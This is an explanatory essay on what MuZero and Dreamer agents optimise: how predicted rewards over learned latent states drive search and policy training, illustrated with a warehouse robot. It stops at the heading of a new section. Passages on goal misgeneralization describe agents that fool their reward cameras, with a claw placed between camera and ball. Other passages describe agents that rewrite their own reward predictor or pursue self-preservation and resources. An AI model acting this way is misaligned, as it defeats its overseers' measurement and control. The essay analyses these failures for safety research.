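# What MuZero and Dreamer agents pursue: rewards predicted over learned latent states

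## What has to be decided, and the terms it needs

MuZero and Dreamer are reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions that maximize the total of a number called reward. DeepMind built MuZero to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without giving it the rules. Dreamer is a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. According to Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the third version was the first agent to make diamonds in the video game Minecraft without data from human players. Both MuZero and Dreamer learn a model of their environment and rank courses of action by the reward that this model predicts. The model runs on vectors of numbers inside a neural network, which stand in for the environment. So it is an open question whether such an agent pursues something in the world, a quirk of its own internal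 encoding, or predicted reward as such.

### States, actions, reward

The standard mathematical description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected reward for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

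The agent's target is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example of Murphy's, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does better by reaching the reward sooner. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so the discount factor also sets a kind of life expectancy. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a life expectancy of about two seconds.

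The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state onwards if the agent follows the policy. For the best possible policy, values obey Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \big]$$

In words, a state is worth the reward for the best next action plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads.

A model-free agent can learn to act well without estimating the transition rule. It can keep a table or network of values and update it after every step. If the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives $r$, it shifts $V(s)$ a little towards $r + \gamma V(s')$. It can also adjust its policy directly, making actions more likely when they led to high returns. Model-free methods tend to need a great deal of experience, which is hard to collect on a real machine. A model-based agent learns a world model, which is an estimate of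 the transition rule and the reward function, and works out its policy from that. It can look ahead through the model when choosing an action, as MuZero does, or train a policy on trajectories that the model generates, as Dreamer does. In both cases a learned network called the reward predictor estimates the rewards along the simulated trajectories.

### Latent states

The Markov decision process assumes that the agent sees the state, but a robot gets only a camera image, perhaps a noisy one, of whatever is in front of it. Murphy therefore distinguishes the state of the environment, the observation that reaches the agent, and the internal state that the agent maintains. An image of a door may fit many places in a building, each of which requires a different action, so the agent has to combine the new image with what it has seen and done before. It does this by computing a new internal state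 from the old one, the last action and the latest observation.

In MuZero and Dreamer, this internal state is a latent state, a vector that a trained network computes from observations to represent the agent's situation. Engineers don't choose what its entries mean. Through training, the entries come to encode whatever helped the network reduce its errors, which might be a crate's position or the brightness of a patch of floor that happened to correlate with that position. The policy, the reward predictor and the value network (which outputs expected total future reward) all take the latent state as input. If two different scenes in the warehouse produce the same latent state, the agent treats them alike.

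### A robot, a crate and a camera

A warehouse robot has the job of putting crates on a marked pad. It receives reward 1 at every step when the reading from a fixed camera above the pad is "crate on the pad", and 0 at all other steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crate that stays on the pad for good gives a discounted return of 100 from the moment the reward starts, and 86 from 15 steps earlier.

The robot's networks compute the latent state from images from its own forward-facing camera. During training, a lamp over the pad happened to come on whenever a load rested there, and the robot happened to back away towards the loading door after every delivery. So whenever it saw a loaded pad, the pad was lit and the robot was on the door side. There are three possible answers to what this robot pursues.

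- **The crate being on the pad.** The latent state records where the crate is, and the reward predictor responds to that. The crate's position is a world feature, a fact about the environment outside the agent.
- **The pattern that usually accompanies it.** The latent state has a component that responds to a lit pad seen from the door side, and the reward predictor relies on that component. This is a representation artifact: it predicts reward in training but does not track the rewarded fact elsewhere.
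- **A high output of the reward predictor.** Crates and lamps matter only so far as they raise this number, and anything else that raised it would do as well.

On an ordinary shift nobody could tell these apart, because in each case the robot fetches a crate, sets it down and backs off. Changes to the warehouse would reveal the differences.

| Change | Pursues the crate on the pad | Pursues the lit-pad pattern | Pursues predicted reward |
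|---|---|---|---|
| Someone switches the lamp on over an empty pad | Fetches a crate | Drives to the door side and stays there, without a crate | Takes whichever course has the higher predicted reward |
| The lamp burns out | Delivers as before | Delivers erratically or stops, since no delivery brings the lit view | Depends on the predictor's output for a crate on a dark pad |
| Glare on a wet floor makes the predictor's output far too high | Delivers as before | Delivers as before, unless the glare sets off the same pattern | Leaves the crates and drives to the glare |
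| The robot can rewrite its own reward predictor | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Sets its output to the maximum |

The columns are less separate than they look. If the predictor relies only on the lit-pad pattern, a robot that pursues predicted reward and one that pursues the pattern behave identically until something other than the pattern can change the prediction.

The reward for getting "the crate on the pad" depends on the camera's reading, so a photograph of a loaded pad taped in front of the lens would earn it too. The reading is itself a fact about the world, though not the one the designers care about. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on an online reference site about AI alignment, designers reward an agent when its sensors show an apricot on a plate. They expect that only a real apricot will do, but a capable enough agent would have other ways of producing the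 same sensor readings. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent left to work out what the reward was for may conclude that it was for the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this. In the warehouse, as long as the camera works, every training run fits "get the crate onto the pad" and "get the camera to read 'crate on the pad'" equally well.

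*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a real case of this problem. People watching video rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball, and the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to grasp it. Ngo and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goals correlate most consistently with reward, and they give three ways a wrong goal can correlate with it. The reward may be consistently mistaken, as when the overhead camera registers any brown box as a crate. The goal may concern the mechanism that delivers the reward, here the camera. Or a feature of the environment, like the lamp, may happen to correlate with reward.

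### Two senses of "pursue"

A robot that ranks its actions by predicted reward need not belong in the last column of the table, because "pursue" has more than one meaning.

In one sense, an agent pursues whatever its algorithm is built to maximise. PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, is a clear example, and the one Ngo and colleagues use. At each step, PlaNet proposes many action sequences of a fixed length. Its transition model predicts a trajectory of latent states for each sequence, and its reward model estimates the reward along that trajectory. PlaNet then uses the total predicted rewards to refine its proposals. Reading the code is enough to establish that PlaNet maximises predicted reward over latent states.

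This differs from the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a *received* signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even someone who accepts the hypothesis has to allow that PlaNet chooses actions by summing predictions of the signal, not the signal itself.

In the other sense, an agent pursues what its behaviour tracks when circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward function $R$ used in training, from the behavioral objective, which is the reward function $R'$ that the agent appears to optimise in a new environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent remains capable but earns little reward because $R'$ differs from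 $R$.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

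These agents were model-free, so the results do not carry over directly to MuZero or Dreamer, but they do show how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. Running to the end of a CoinRun level is consistent with both "move right" and "move to the tall wall", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right". The agent also had more than one proxy, since the network that chose actions had learned a direction while the network that estimated value had learned a location.

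Their formal definition keeps this ambiguity. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did in the test environment. One asks how probable $\tau$ is if it came from an agent optimising some reward function, averaged over many candidate functions, and how probable it is if it came from a mere "device", a policy that optimises nothing. If the agent hypothesis does better on average and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. Bayes' rule then gives

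$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior weight of the candidate $R$. The result is a spread of credence over possible goals. It narrows only as one observes the agent in situations where the candidates recommend different things, which is why the warehouse table consists of changes.

A sound test of what an agent pursues has to rule out incompetence, which can look like a strange goal. If the robot drops crates in a cold warehouse because its gripper stiffens, the failure is not evidence of what it pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning, therefore requires that the system still be able to carry out the intended goal in the new setting. Ngo and colleagues point out that if an agent with a world model has a systematically biased reward model, a better transition model could make matters worse,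 because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong thing. A warehouse robot with a biased reward model and an accurate transition model would take the shortest route to the lit, empty pad.

Both senses can apply to the same machine. The robot is built to maximise predicted reward, and its behaviour also pursues crates if the predictor's output keeps tracking them in new situations. Ngo and colleagues take much the same view of PlaNet. They count outcomes in the environment as its goals if its reward model has learned robust representations of those outcomes, but they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

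### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, and so would tend to pursue them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement, self-preservation, preserving one's goals and acquiring resources, and notes exceptions, especially where other agents respond to what one's goals are. The best-known statement is Nick Bostrom's, from 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the weaker claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals from the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The stronger claim needs further argument because agents may have several goals at once. For example, Thorstad would not rob a bank, even though money would help him achieve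 many of his goals.

Whether the claim applies depends on what the goals are about. The argument is strongest when the goal is an outcome in the world over a long period, because means are useful for bringing about outcomes. If the warehouse robot pursues crates on the pad, then a charged battery, a clear aisle and staying switched on all increase the number of future steps with a crate in place. If its discount factor gives it a horizon of two seconds, a spare battery is no use to it. Ngo and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that fetches coffee, which has a use for survival only until the coffee arrives. The argument is weaker for a goal about the manner of acting. If the robot got reward 1 for every step on which it kept below walking pace, it could earn the maximum by standing still. More equipment would not help it, though staying switched on still would.

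Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but doubts that it predicts much, because we sometimes can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. He thinks the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The warehouse robot is not such an agent, so we need to know its goals before we can use the claim to predict much about its behavior.

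To understand what MuZero and Dreamer pursue, we first need to know how they get from a predicted reward to an action. The latent state comes next, because predicted reward can depend on the crate's position only if the latent state encodes that position. We can then compare predicted reward with the reward the agent receives, and ask whether search or the trained networks determine what the agent pursues. Answering these questions first makes it easier to interpret experiments that change the reward or the cues, which bear most directly on behaviour. Most of those experiments don't cover agents that can alter their own reward, so that case comes next and has to rely on their results. Claims about resources, options and self-preservation come last because they depend on what the agent's goals are about.

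## Trace how predicted reward reaches an action

MuZero uses its reward predictor whenever it picks a move, whereas Dreamer uses it only while training its policy network. An error in the predictor can therefore change MuZero's choice of move directly, but it can affect Dreamer's actions only through what the policy network learns.

### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build MuZero's world model from three neural-network functions. The representation function $h$ takes the observations so far and outputs a latent state, $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$. For an Atari game, its input consists of the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state:

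$$r^k,\, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

The reward output of $g$ is MuZero's reward predictor. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs action probabilities and a value, $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$, so it is both the policy network and the value network.

The superscript $k$ counts hypothetical steps into the future. Observations enter only at step 0, through $h$. In the warehouse, the model would take in the robot's camera images once, and "drive forward" and "lower the forks" would then each produce a new vector and a predicted reward for that step. The model would not produce images of the robot's later positions. The dynamics function is deterministic, so taking a given action from a given latent state always leads to the same next latent state.

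MuZero's latent states only have to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy. They don't have to match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. Since MuZero doesn't have the rules of the game, it filters out illegal moves only at the root of its search, where the environment supplies a list of legal ones. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network, which soon learns to give very little probability to moves that never occur in the games it trains on.

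### What MuZero's networks learn to predict

To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the observations at its start, feeds the recorded actions through $g$ for $K=5$ steps, and compares the outputs at each step with targets. The loss is

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big( E_k^r + E_k^v + E_k^p \big) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $E_k^r$, $E_k^v$ and $E_k^p$ measure the mismatch in reward, value and policy at step $k$, and the last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small.

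The reward target $u_{t+k}$ is the reward that the environment delivered at that step. The loss trains the predictor to match that reward, not to predict high rewards.

The value target $z$ adds up the next $n$ received rewards and then relies on an estimate for everything after them:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

For Atari, $n$ is 10. The final term $\nu_{t+n}$ is the value that MuZero's search computed ten steps later from predicted rewards and the value network. With a discount of 0.997, this term has weight 0.97. In a game that rarely gives reward, nearly all of the value target therefore comes from the agent's own predictions. Received reward corrects those predictions only gradually, as its effect spreads to the value estimates of earlier steps.

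The policy target $\pi$ is the share of search visits that each action received. The policy network learns to match this target, so it comes to favor the actions visited most in searches that used predicted reward.

Atari scores vary widely in size, so for those games MuZero compresses each reward with a square-root transform and predicts it as a set of weights on 601 bins labelled from −300 to 300. A compressed target of 3.7, for example, becomes a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. To get the reward used in the search, MuZero takes the weighted average of the predicted bins and undoes the compression. When the prediction is split between rewards of 0 and 10, the search uses a value in between.

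### The search

Before every move, MuZero runs simulations from the current latent state, 50 in Atari and 800 in board games. These build a tree in which each node is a latent state and each branch is an action. For every branch, MuZero stores the visit count $N$, the mean estimated return $Q$, the policy network's probability $P$, the predicted reward and the next latent state.

A simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each node it takes the action that maximises

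$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \left( \log\frac{1 + c_2 + \sum_b N(s,b)}{c_2} + c_1 \right)$$

Schrittwieser and colleagues set the constant $c_1$ to 1.25 and $c_2$ to 19,652. The term $\bar{Q}$ favours actions that have looked good so far. The rest of the expression favours actions that the policy network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits to an action accumulate. With a few hundred visits or fewer, the logarithm is close to zero and the last bracket stays near 1.25.

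Eventually the simulation takes a branch that it has not tried before. There it runs $g$ once, to get the predicted reward and the new latent state, and $f$ once, to get the action probabilities and value for that state. It then passes an estimate back up the path. For a node at depth $k$ and a new leaf at depth $l$, the estimate is

$$G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma r^{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k-1} r^l + \gamma^{l-k} v^l$$

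It is the sum of the predicted rewards along the path and the discounted output of the value network at the leaf. MuZero updates the mean $Q$ of each branch on the path with this number. Since returns in Atari have no fixed range, MuZero rescales every $Q$ to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far, to get $\bar{Q}$.

When the simulations are finished, the agent draws its action according to the visit counts at the root:

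$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

In the Atari runs, the temperature $T$ was 1 for the first 500,000 training steps, 0.5 for the next 250,000 and 0.25 for the rest, so action selection became greedier.

### A choice that an error reverses

Suppose a game offers two actions. Action A moves the agent towards a prize a few steps away. Its predicted reward is 0, and the value network outputs 0.9 for the latent state it leads to. Action B grabs a smaller prize at once, with a predicted reward of 0.5 and a next value of 0.2. With a discount of 0.997, the estimates are

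$$A:\; 0 + 0.997 \times 0.9 = 0.897 \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.5 + 0.997 \times 0.2 = 0.699$$

and A is better by 0.198. Now let the reward predictor be 0.3 too high for B. B's estimate becomes $0.8 + 0.199 = 0.999$, and B comes out ahead. Any overestimate of B's reward above 0.198 would do the same, even if the dynamics function and the value network were right about everything.

A modest gap in estimated value can produce a large gap in visit counts. Suppose that the policy network gives A and B equal probability, that the search has tried each once, and that every later simulation returns the same two estimates. The rescaling then turns the higher estimate into 1 and the lower into 0, however close together they were. Under the selection rule, 50 simulations give the action with the higher estimate 46 visits and the other 4. At $T = 1$ the agent picks the action with the higher estimate 92% of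 the time, and at $T = 0.25$ it picks the other less than once in 10,000 moves. The search favours A with the correct predictor and B with the faulty one, and the split of visits is the same even though B's lead in estimated value is only 0.1. If the policy network had given A a probability of 0.95, the search with the faulty predictor would still have made 42 of its 50 visits to B. A real tree holds many different values, so the effect of rescaling is rarely this extreme.

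If the agent is still learning when it takes B, the recording stores the 0.5 that the environment delivers, and training on the reward loss lowers the predicted reward. An agent whose training has ended makes the same mistake every time it meets that position.

Search results also feed back into training. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches positions from old games again with the latest networks and uses the new results as the policy target in 80% of its updates. A change in the reward predictor can therefore change what the policy network learns from those games, without any new moves in the environment.

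### Board games have no reward prediction

In Go, chess and shogi, the reward is +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, and it comes at the last move. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in their appendix on training that they omit the reward prediction loss for these games because there are no intermediate rewards to predict, and their list of equations sets that loss to zero for games. A footnote in the main text seems to contradict this, since it mentions a squared-error loss for "rewards and values" in the three board games. The appendix is the better guide because it covers the point directly and includes a reason.

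The search for board games also assumes a discount of 1 and no rewards along the way, so the formula for $G^k$ reduces to $v^l$, the value network's output at the leaf. The training target for that output is the actual result of the game, with no estimate from a later search mixed in. A chess-playing MuZero therefore ranks its moves by predicted final result and the policy network's probabilities, and has no trained reward predictor that could be wrong.

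MuZero relies on its value network to recognise that a game has ended. The search tree does not treat final positions differently from others, so a simulation can continue past checkmate. In training, a finished game counts as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same result for every move after the end. The Atari version works the same way but also has a reward predictor.

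### Dreamer's world model

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) replaced PlaNet's planning at every step with a policy network that learns from trajectories in the world model. The third version, DreamerV3, has the most complete published account. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes it, and the 2025 *Nature* paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), reports that a single configuration beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks.

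DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. The recurrent part $h_t$ is a running summary of the past, and the part $z_t$ is a set of discrete variables that depend on the current observation $x_t$. The model consists of six networks:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sequence model:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{dynamics predictor:}\quad & \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)\\
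\text{reward predictor:}\quad & \hat{r}_t \sim p(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{continue predictor:}\quad & \hat{c}_t \sim p(\hat{c}_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat{x}_t \sim p(\hat{x}_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The dynamics predictor estimates $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, without the observation that the encoder needs, so the model can run forward without the environment. The continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on (1) or ends (0). The decoder reconstructs the observation from the latent state.

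The world model learns from recorded experience. One part of its loss penalises errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and continuation flag. Another trains the sequence model and dynamics predictor to predict the encoder's output. A third, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to make its output easier to predict. As in MuZero, the reward predictor is trained to match the reward received.

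### The lambda-return

Dreamer's policy network, the actor, learns from imagined trajectories that it generates with the world model. Each trajectory starts from a latent state that the encoder computed from recorded experience. At each step, the actor samples an action, the world model produces the next latent state, and the reward and continue predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode continues. DreamerV3's imagined trajectories are 16 steps long, and the value network, or critic, accounts for rewards after that.

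To judge an imagined action, Dreamer computes a λ-return, which blends predicted rewards with the critic's estimates at every later step:

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t \big( (1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda \big), \qquad R_T^\lambda = v_T$$

The parameter λ sets how much the return relies on the rewards along the trajectory rather than on the critic's estimate. The DreamerV3 paper prints $v_t$ where this formula has $v_{t+1}$. This formula follows the 2019 definition, which uses the critic's value of a later state, because the value of the current state already includes $r_t$ and would count it twice.

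Here is an imagined trajectory of three steps, with $\gamma = 0.997$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and every continuation flag at 1. The reward predictor outputs 0, 0 and 1. The critic outputs 1.25, 1.25 and 1.3 for the three states, and 0.5 for the state at which the trajectory stops. The calculation runs backwards:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_4 &= 0.5\\
R_3 &= 1 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5) = 1.499\\
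R_2 &= 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 1.3 + 0.95 \times 1.499) = 1.484\\
R_1 &= 0 + 0.997\,(0.05 \times 1.25 + 0.95 \times 1.484) = 1.468
\end{aligned}
$$

The critic predicted a return of 1.25 from the first state, and the trajectory's return was 1.468. The difference, called the advantage, is +0.218, so training makes the first action more likely.

Suppose the environment would have given a reward of 0.7 at the third step, so that the predicted reward was 0.3 too high, as it was for action B. Carried back two steps, this error adds 0.269 to the return for the first state. With the correct reward, that return would have been 1.199 and the advantage −0.051, so training would have made the action less likely.

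The continue predictor can affect the return just as much. If it had output 0 at the second step, the formula would have cut off everything after that step, including the reward of 1, and the return for the first state would have been 0.062. The agent can therefore avoid a good course of action because the predictor wrongly predicts an ending, or favor a fatal one because the predictor misses an ending.

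### From lambda-return to policy

DreamerV3's actor minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \mathrm{sg}\!\left( \frac{R_t^\lambda - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)} \right) \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)] \right]$$

The fraction is the advantage, scaled down when returns are widely spread. $S$ is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns, smoothed over time. The floor of 1 keeps the formula from amplifying tiny returns when rewards are sparse. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat the fraction as a constant. The last term, with $\eta = 0.0003$, encourages exploration by rewarding randomness in the policy.

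The critic learns to predict the λ-returns of the imagined trajectories. It also learns from recorded trajectories, using the rewards the agent received, at 0.3 times the weight. Hafner and colleagues added this for environments where reward is hard to predict. Apart from this, received reward influences the actor only through the reward predictor trained on it.

DreamerV3's actor depends on these predictions, and errors in them delayed the start of learning during the agent's development. Hafner and colleagues noticed that the reward predictor and critic, which have random weights before training, could predict large rewards that did not exist in the environment. They fixed this by setting the output weights of both networks to zero, so that a new agent predicts no reward.

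### What runs when the agent acts

When acting in the environment, DreamerV3 encodes the latest observation, updates its recurrent state and samples an action from the actor, without looking ahead. None of these steps uses the reward predictor, the critic or the decoder, so deleting the reward predictor from a trained DreamerV3 with frozen weights would not change how it acts. Deleting the reward predictor from a MuZero agent that plays Atari would change its choices from the next move, because its search adds up predicted rewards.

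The glare on the warehouse floor inflates the reward predictor's output. If neither robot encountered it in training, a MuZero robot will steer toward it as soon as its search reaches a latent state that includes the glare. The inflated prediction has no such effect on a DreamerV3 robot, though the robot may behave oddly because the glare changes the latent state its actor takes as input. The prediction would lead this robot to the glare only if training had continued long enough for the actor to practise going there in imagination.

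"Maximises predicted reward" describes how a deployed Dreamer agent's policy was trained. For MuZero on Atari, it also describes how the agent chooses each move, although the policy network guides the search and the value network estimates the return beyond the depth of the tree. How much of MuZero's competence comes from search is a separate question. The difference between the two agents is smaller while Dreamer is still training, because DreamerV3's components learn while the agent acts, so a change in the predictor affects the actor within a number of updates.

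### Which errors shape the latent state

MuZero trains all three functions together, and only the errors in predicted reward, value and policy shape the latent state. The gradient from an error in the reward predicted five steps ahead passes back through the dynamics function to the representation function. MuZero halves the gradient each time it enters the dynamics function. Board games have no reward loss, so there only the value and policy errors shape the latent state.

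Dreamer's decoder adds a signal unrelated to the task. In 2019, Hafner and colleagues thought that predicting future rewards alone should in principle be enough, given a large and varied dataset. With limited data, and especially with sparse rewards, they expected the model to benefit from learning about the observations as well.

Hafner and colleagues tested the two signals separately in DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. One variant blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction from shaping the latent state, and another blocked the gradients from reconstruction. Performance depended predominantly on reconstruction, unlike in most earlier algorithms. This shows that a Dreamer agent can score well with a latent state that reward did little to shape, though the test measured scores and so doesn't establish which facts that state contains. The reward predictor then has to extract the rewarded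 fact from a state that also encodes everything else the decoder needs.

The actor's objective doesn't alter the world model. In the 2019 version of Dreamer, the training signal passes backwards through the reward predictor to the actor, but the world model's parameters stay fixed during that step. If they could change, the easiest way to raise the imagined return might be to make the predictor output high rewards everywhere.

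### From the first Dreamer to Dreamer 4

All versions of Dreamer compute λ-returns from predicted rewards, but they have made less use of the detail in those predictions over time. In 2019, the actor learned by differentiating the return. The return depends on predicted rewards and values, which depend on imagined states, which depend on imagined actions, and each link is a neural network. Training could therefore work out which small change to an action would raise predicted reward and adjust the actor accordingly. This makes the actor follow the slope of the reward predictor, including any slope that is an accident of the network.

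DreamerV2 replaced the continuous random part of the latent state with discrete variables, according to *MuDreamer* (2024), a paper on a variant that learns without reconstruction. DreamerV3 learns from the size of each advantage alone, as in the loss above, for both discrete and continuous actions. It also changed the reward predictor, which now compresses large numbers logarithmically and predicts a distribution over exponentially spaced bins, whose average becomes the predicted reward. This lets DreamerV3 use the same settings for games with tiny rewards and games with huge ones. MuZero's bins serve a similar purpose.

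*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, whose world model is a large video model. A tokenizer compresses video frames into vectors, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next vectors from past vectors and actions. The world model first learns from 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft. The designers then add a policy network and a reward predictor and train them on the same recordings, so the policy starts by imitating human play. Finally, the policy improves in imagination, training on sequences the world model generates. Murphy compares this recipe to the training of large language models, which also learn first from a large dataset and then from text they generate themselves.

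The rewards come from annotations in the recordings, which log events such as a player mining iron ore. The designers turned these events into 20 tasks, each with a reward of 1 or 0. The reward predictor receives an indicator of the current task and the transformer's representation of the scene, and learns to predict rewards for the present step and several upcoming ones. Information flows from the video model to the reward predictor and policy but not back. Otherwise, the video model might predict a different future depending on the task, when only the agent's actions should make a difference.

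The designers also guarded against optimism in their choice of training data. Half of the data consists of sequences in which a player accomplishes one of the tasks. If the video model learned to predict the future from those sequences, it would predict success too often, so the designers trained its predictions only on the other half, which is a uniform sample.

During imagination training, Dreamer 4 freezes the transformer and updates only the policy and value networks. The policy minimises

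$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\, M^- - \alpha\, M^+ + \beta D$$

$M^+$ is the average log-probability that the policy gives to its imagined actions in states where the advantage was zero or more, and $M^-$ is the same average for states where it was negative. $D$ is the policy's average divergence from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{prior}}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $M^+$ and $M^-$ have equal weight. Only the sign of the advantage counts, so that tasks with different scales of return get equal weight. In the three-step example, Dreamer 4 would treat the advantage of +0.218 like one of +50. An error in predicted reward now matters only when it flips a sign, as the error of 0.3 did there. When the true advantage is close to zero, a tiny error can flip the sign and have as much effect as a large one.

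The last term, with $\beta = 0.3$, penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the policy that imitated human players. Among the versions described here, only Dreamer 4 has such a term. It limits how far the policy can depart from the players' behaviour to gain predicted reward.

Hafner and colleagues also remark in a footnote that training the whole transformer in this phase helps slightly but takes more computation. The losses for video, reward and the imitation policy then have to stay on to preserve those functions. Without them, the policy's objective could change the network that the reward predictor relies on.

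Dreamer 4 never acts in the environment while it learns. DreamerV3 does, so when it receives less reward than predicted, the outcome becomes new training data for its reward predictor. Dreamer 4's reward predictor learns only from fixed recordings. During the last phase, the policy interacts only with the video model and reward predictor, so when it reaches imagined situations the players seldom encountered, there is no received reward to check the prediction against.

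Training on imagined rewards improved the agent's play. Over 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, the policy that only imitated human play crafted an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes and never found a diamond. After imagination training, the agent crafted an iron pickaxe in 29.0% of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. The two policies did about equally well on the easiest items. Training on rewards that one network predicted, in scenes that another network generated, thus transferred to the real game, although the low diamond rate suggests that many of the predictions may not have.

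In those tests, the designers planned the order of the tasks, and predicted reward could steer the agent only towards the next one. The designers wrote a fixed list of prompts, starting with "mine 10 logs" and ending with "mine diamonds" without limit, and the policy pursued whichever prompt was current. The agent needed this help because its discount of 0.997 gave it an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds at 20 steps a second, while experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

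*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses DreamerV3 as a representative example of agents that learn in a latent world model. In its account, DreamerV3's networks predict reward and continuation from the latent state, much as in the 2023 description.

The table sets out what each algorithm maximises. "Predicted" refers to the output of a learned network throughout.

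| Algorithm | Quantity maximised | When | Over which states |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | Discounted predicted rewards along a path, plus the discounted predicted value at its end. An exploration bonus guides the search, and the agent acts on visit counts. | At every move, and again in training, where the policy network learns to match the visit counts | A latent state encoded from real observations, then latent states from the dynamics function |
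| MuZero, board games | Predicted final result, with the same exploration bonus and visit counts | As for Atari | As for Atari |
| Dreamer (2019) | λ-return computed from predicted rewards and values, by differentiating through the world model | In training only | Imagined latent states that start from encoded experience |
| DreamerV3 | λ-return computed from predicted rewards, continuation flags and values, measured against the critic's estimate, plus a small bonus for randomness | In training only, alongside acting in the environment | Imagined latent states, up to 16 steps from encoded experience |
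| Dreamer 4 | Probability of actions whose λ-return matches or beats the value network's estimate, less that of actions that fall short, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | In the last phase of training only, with no access to the environment | Imagined video representations that start from human recordings, for one given task at a time |

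## Establish what the latent state records

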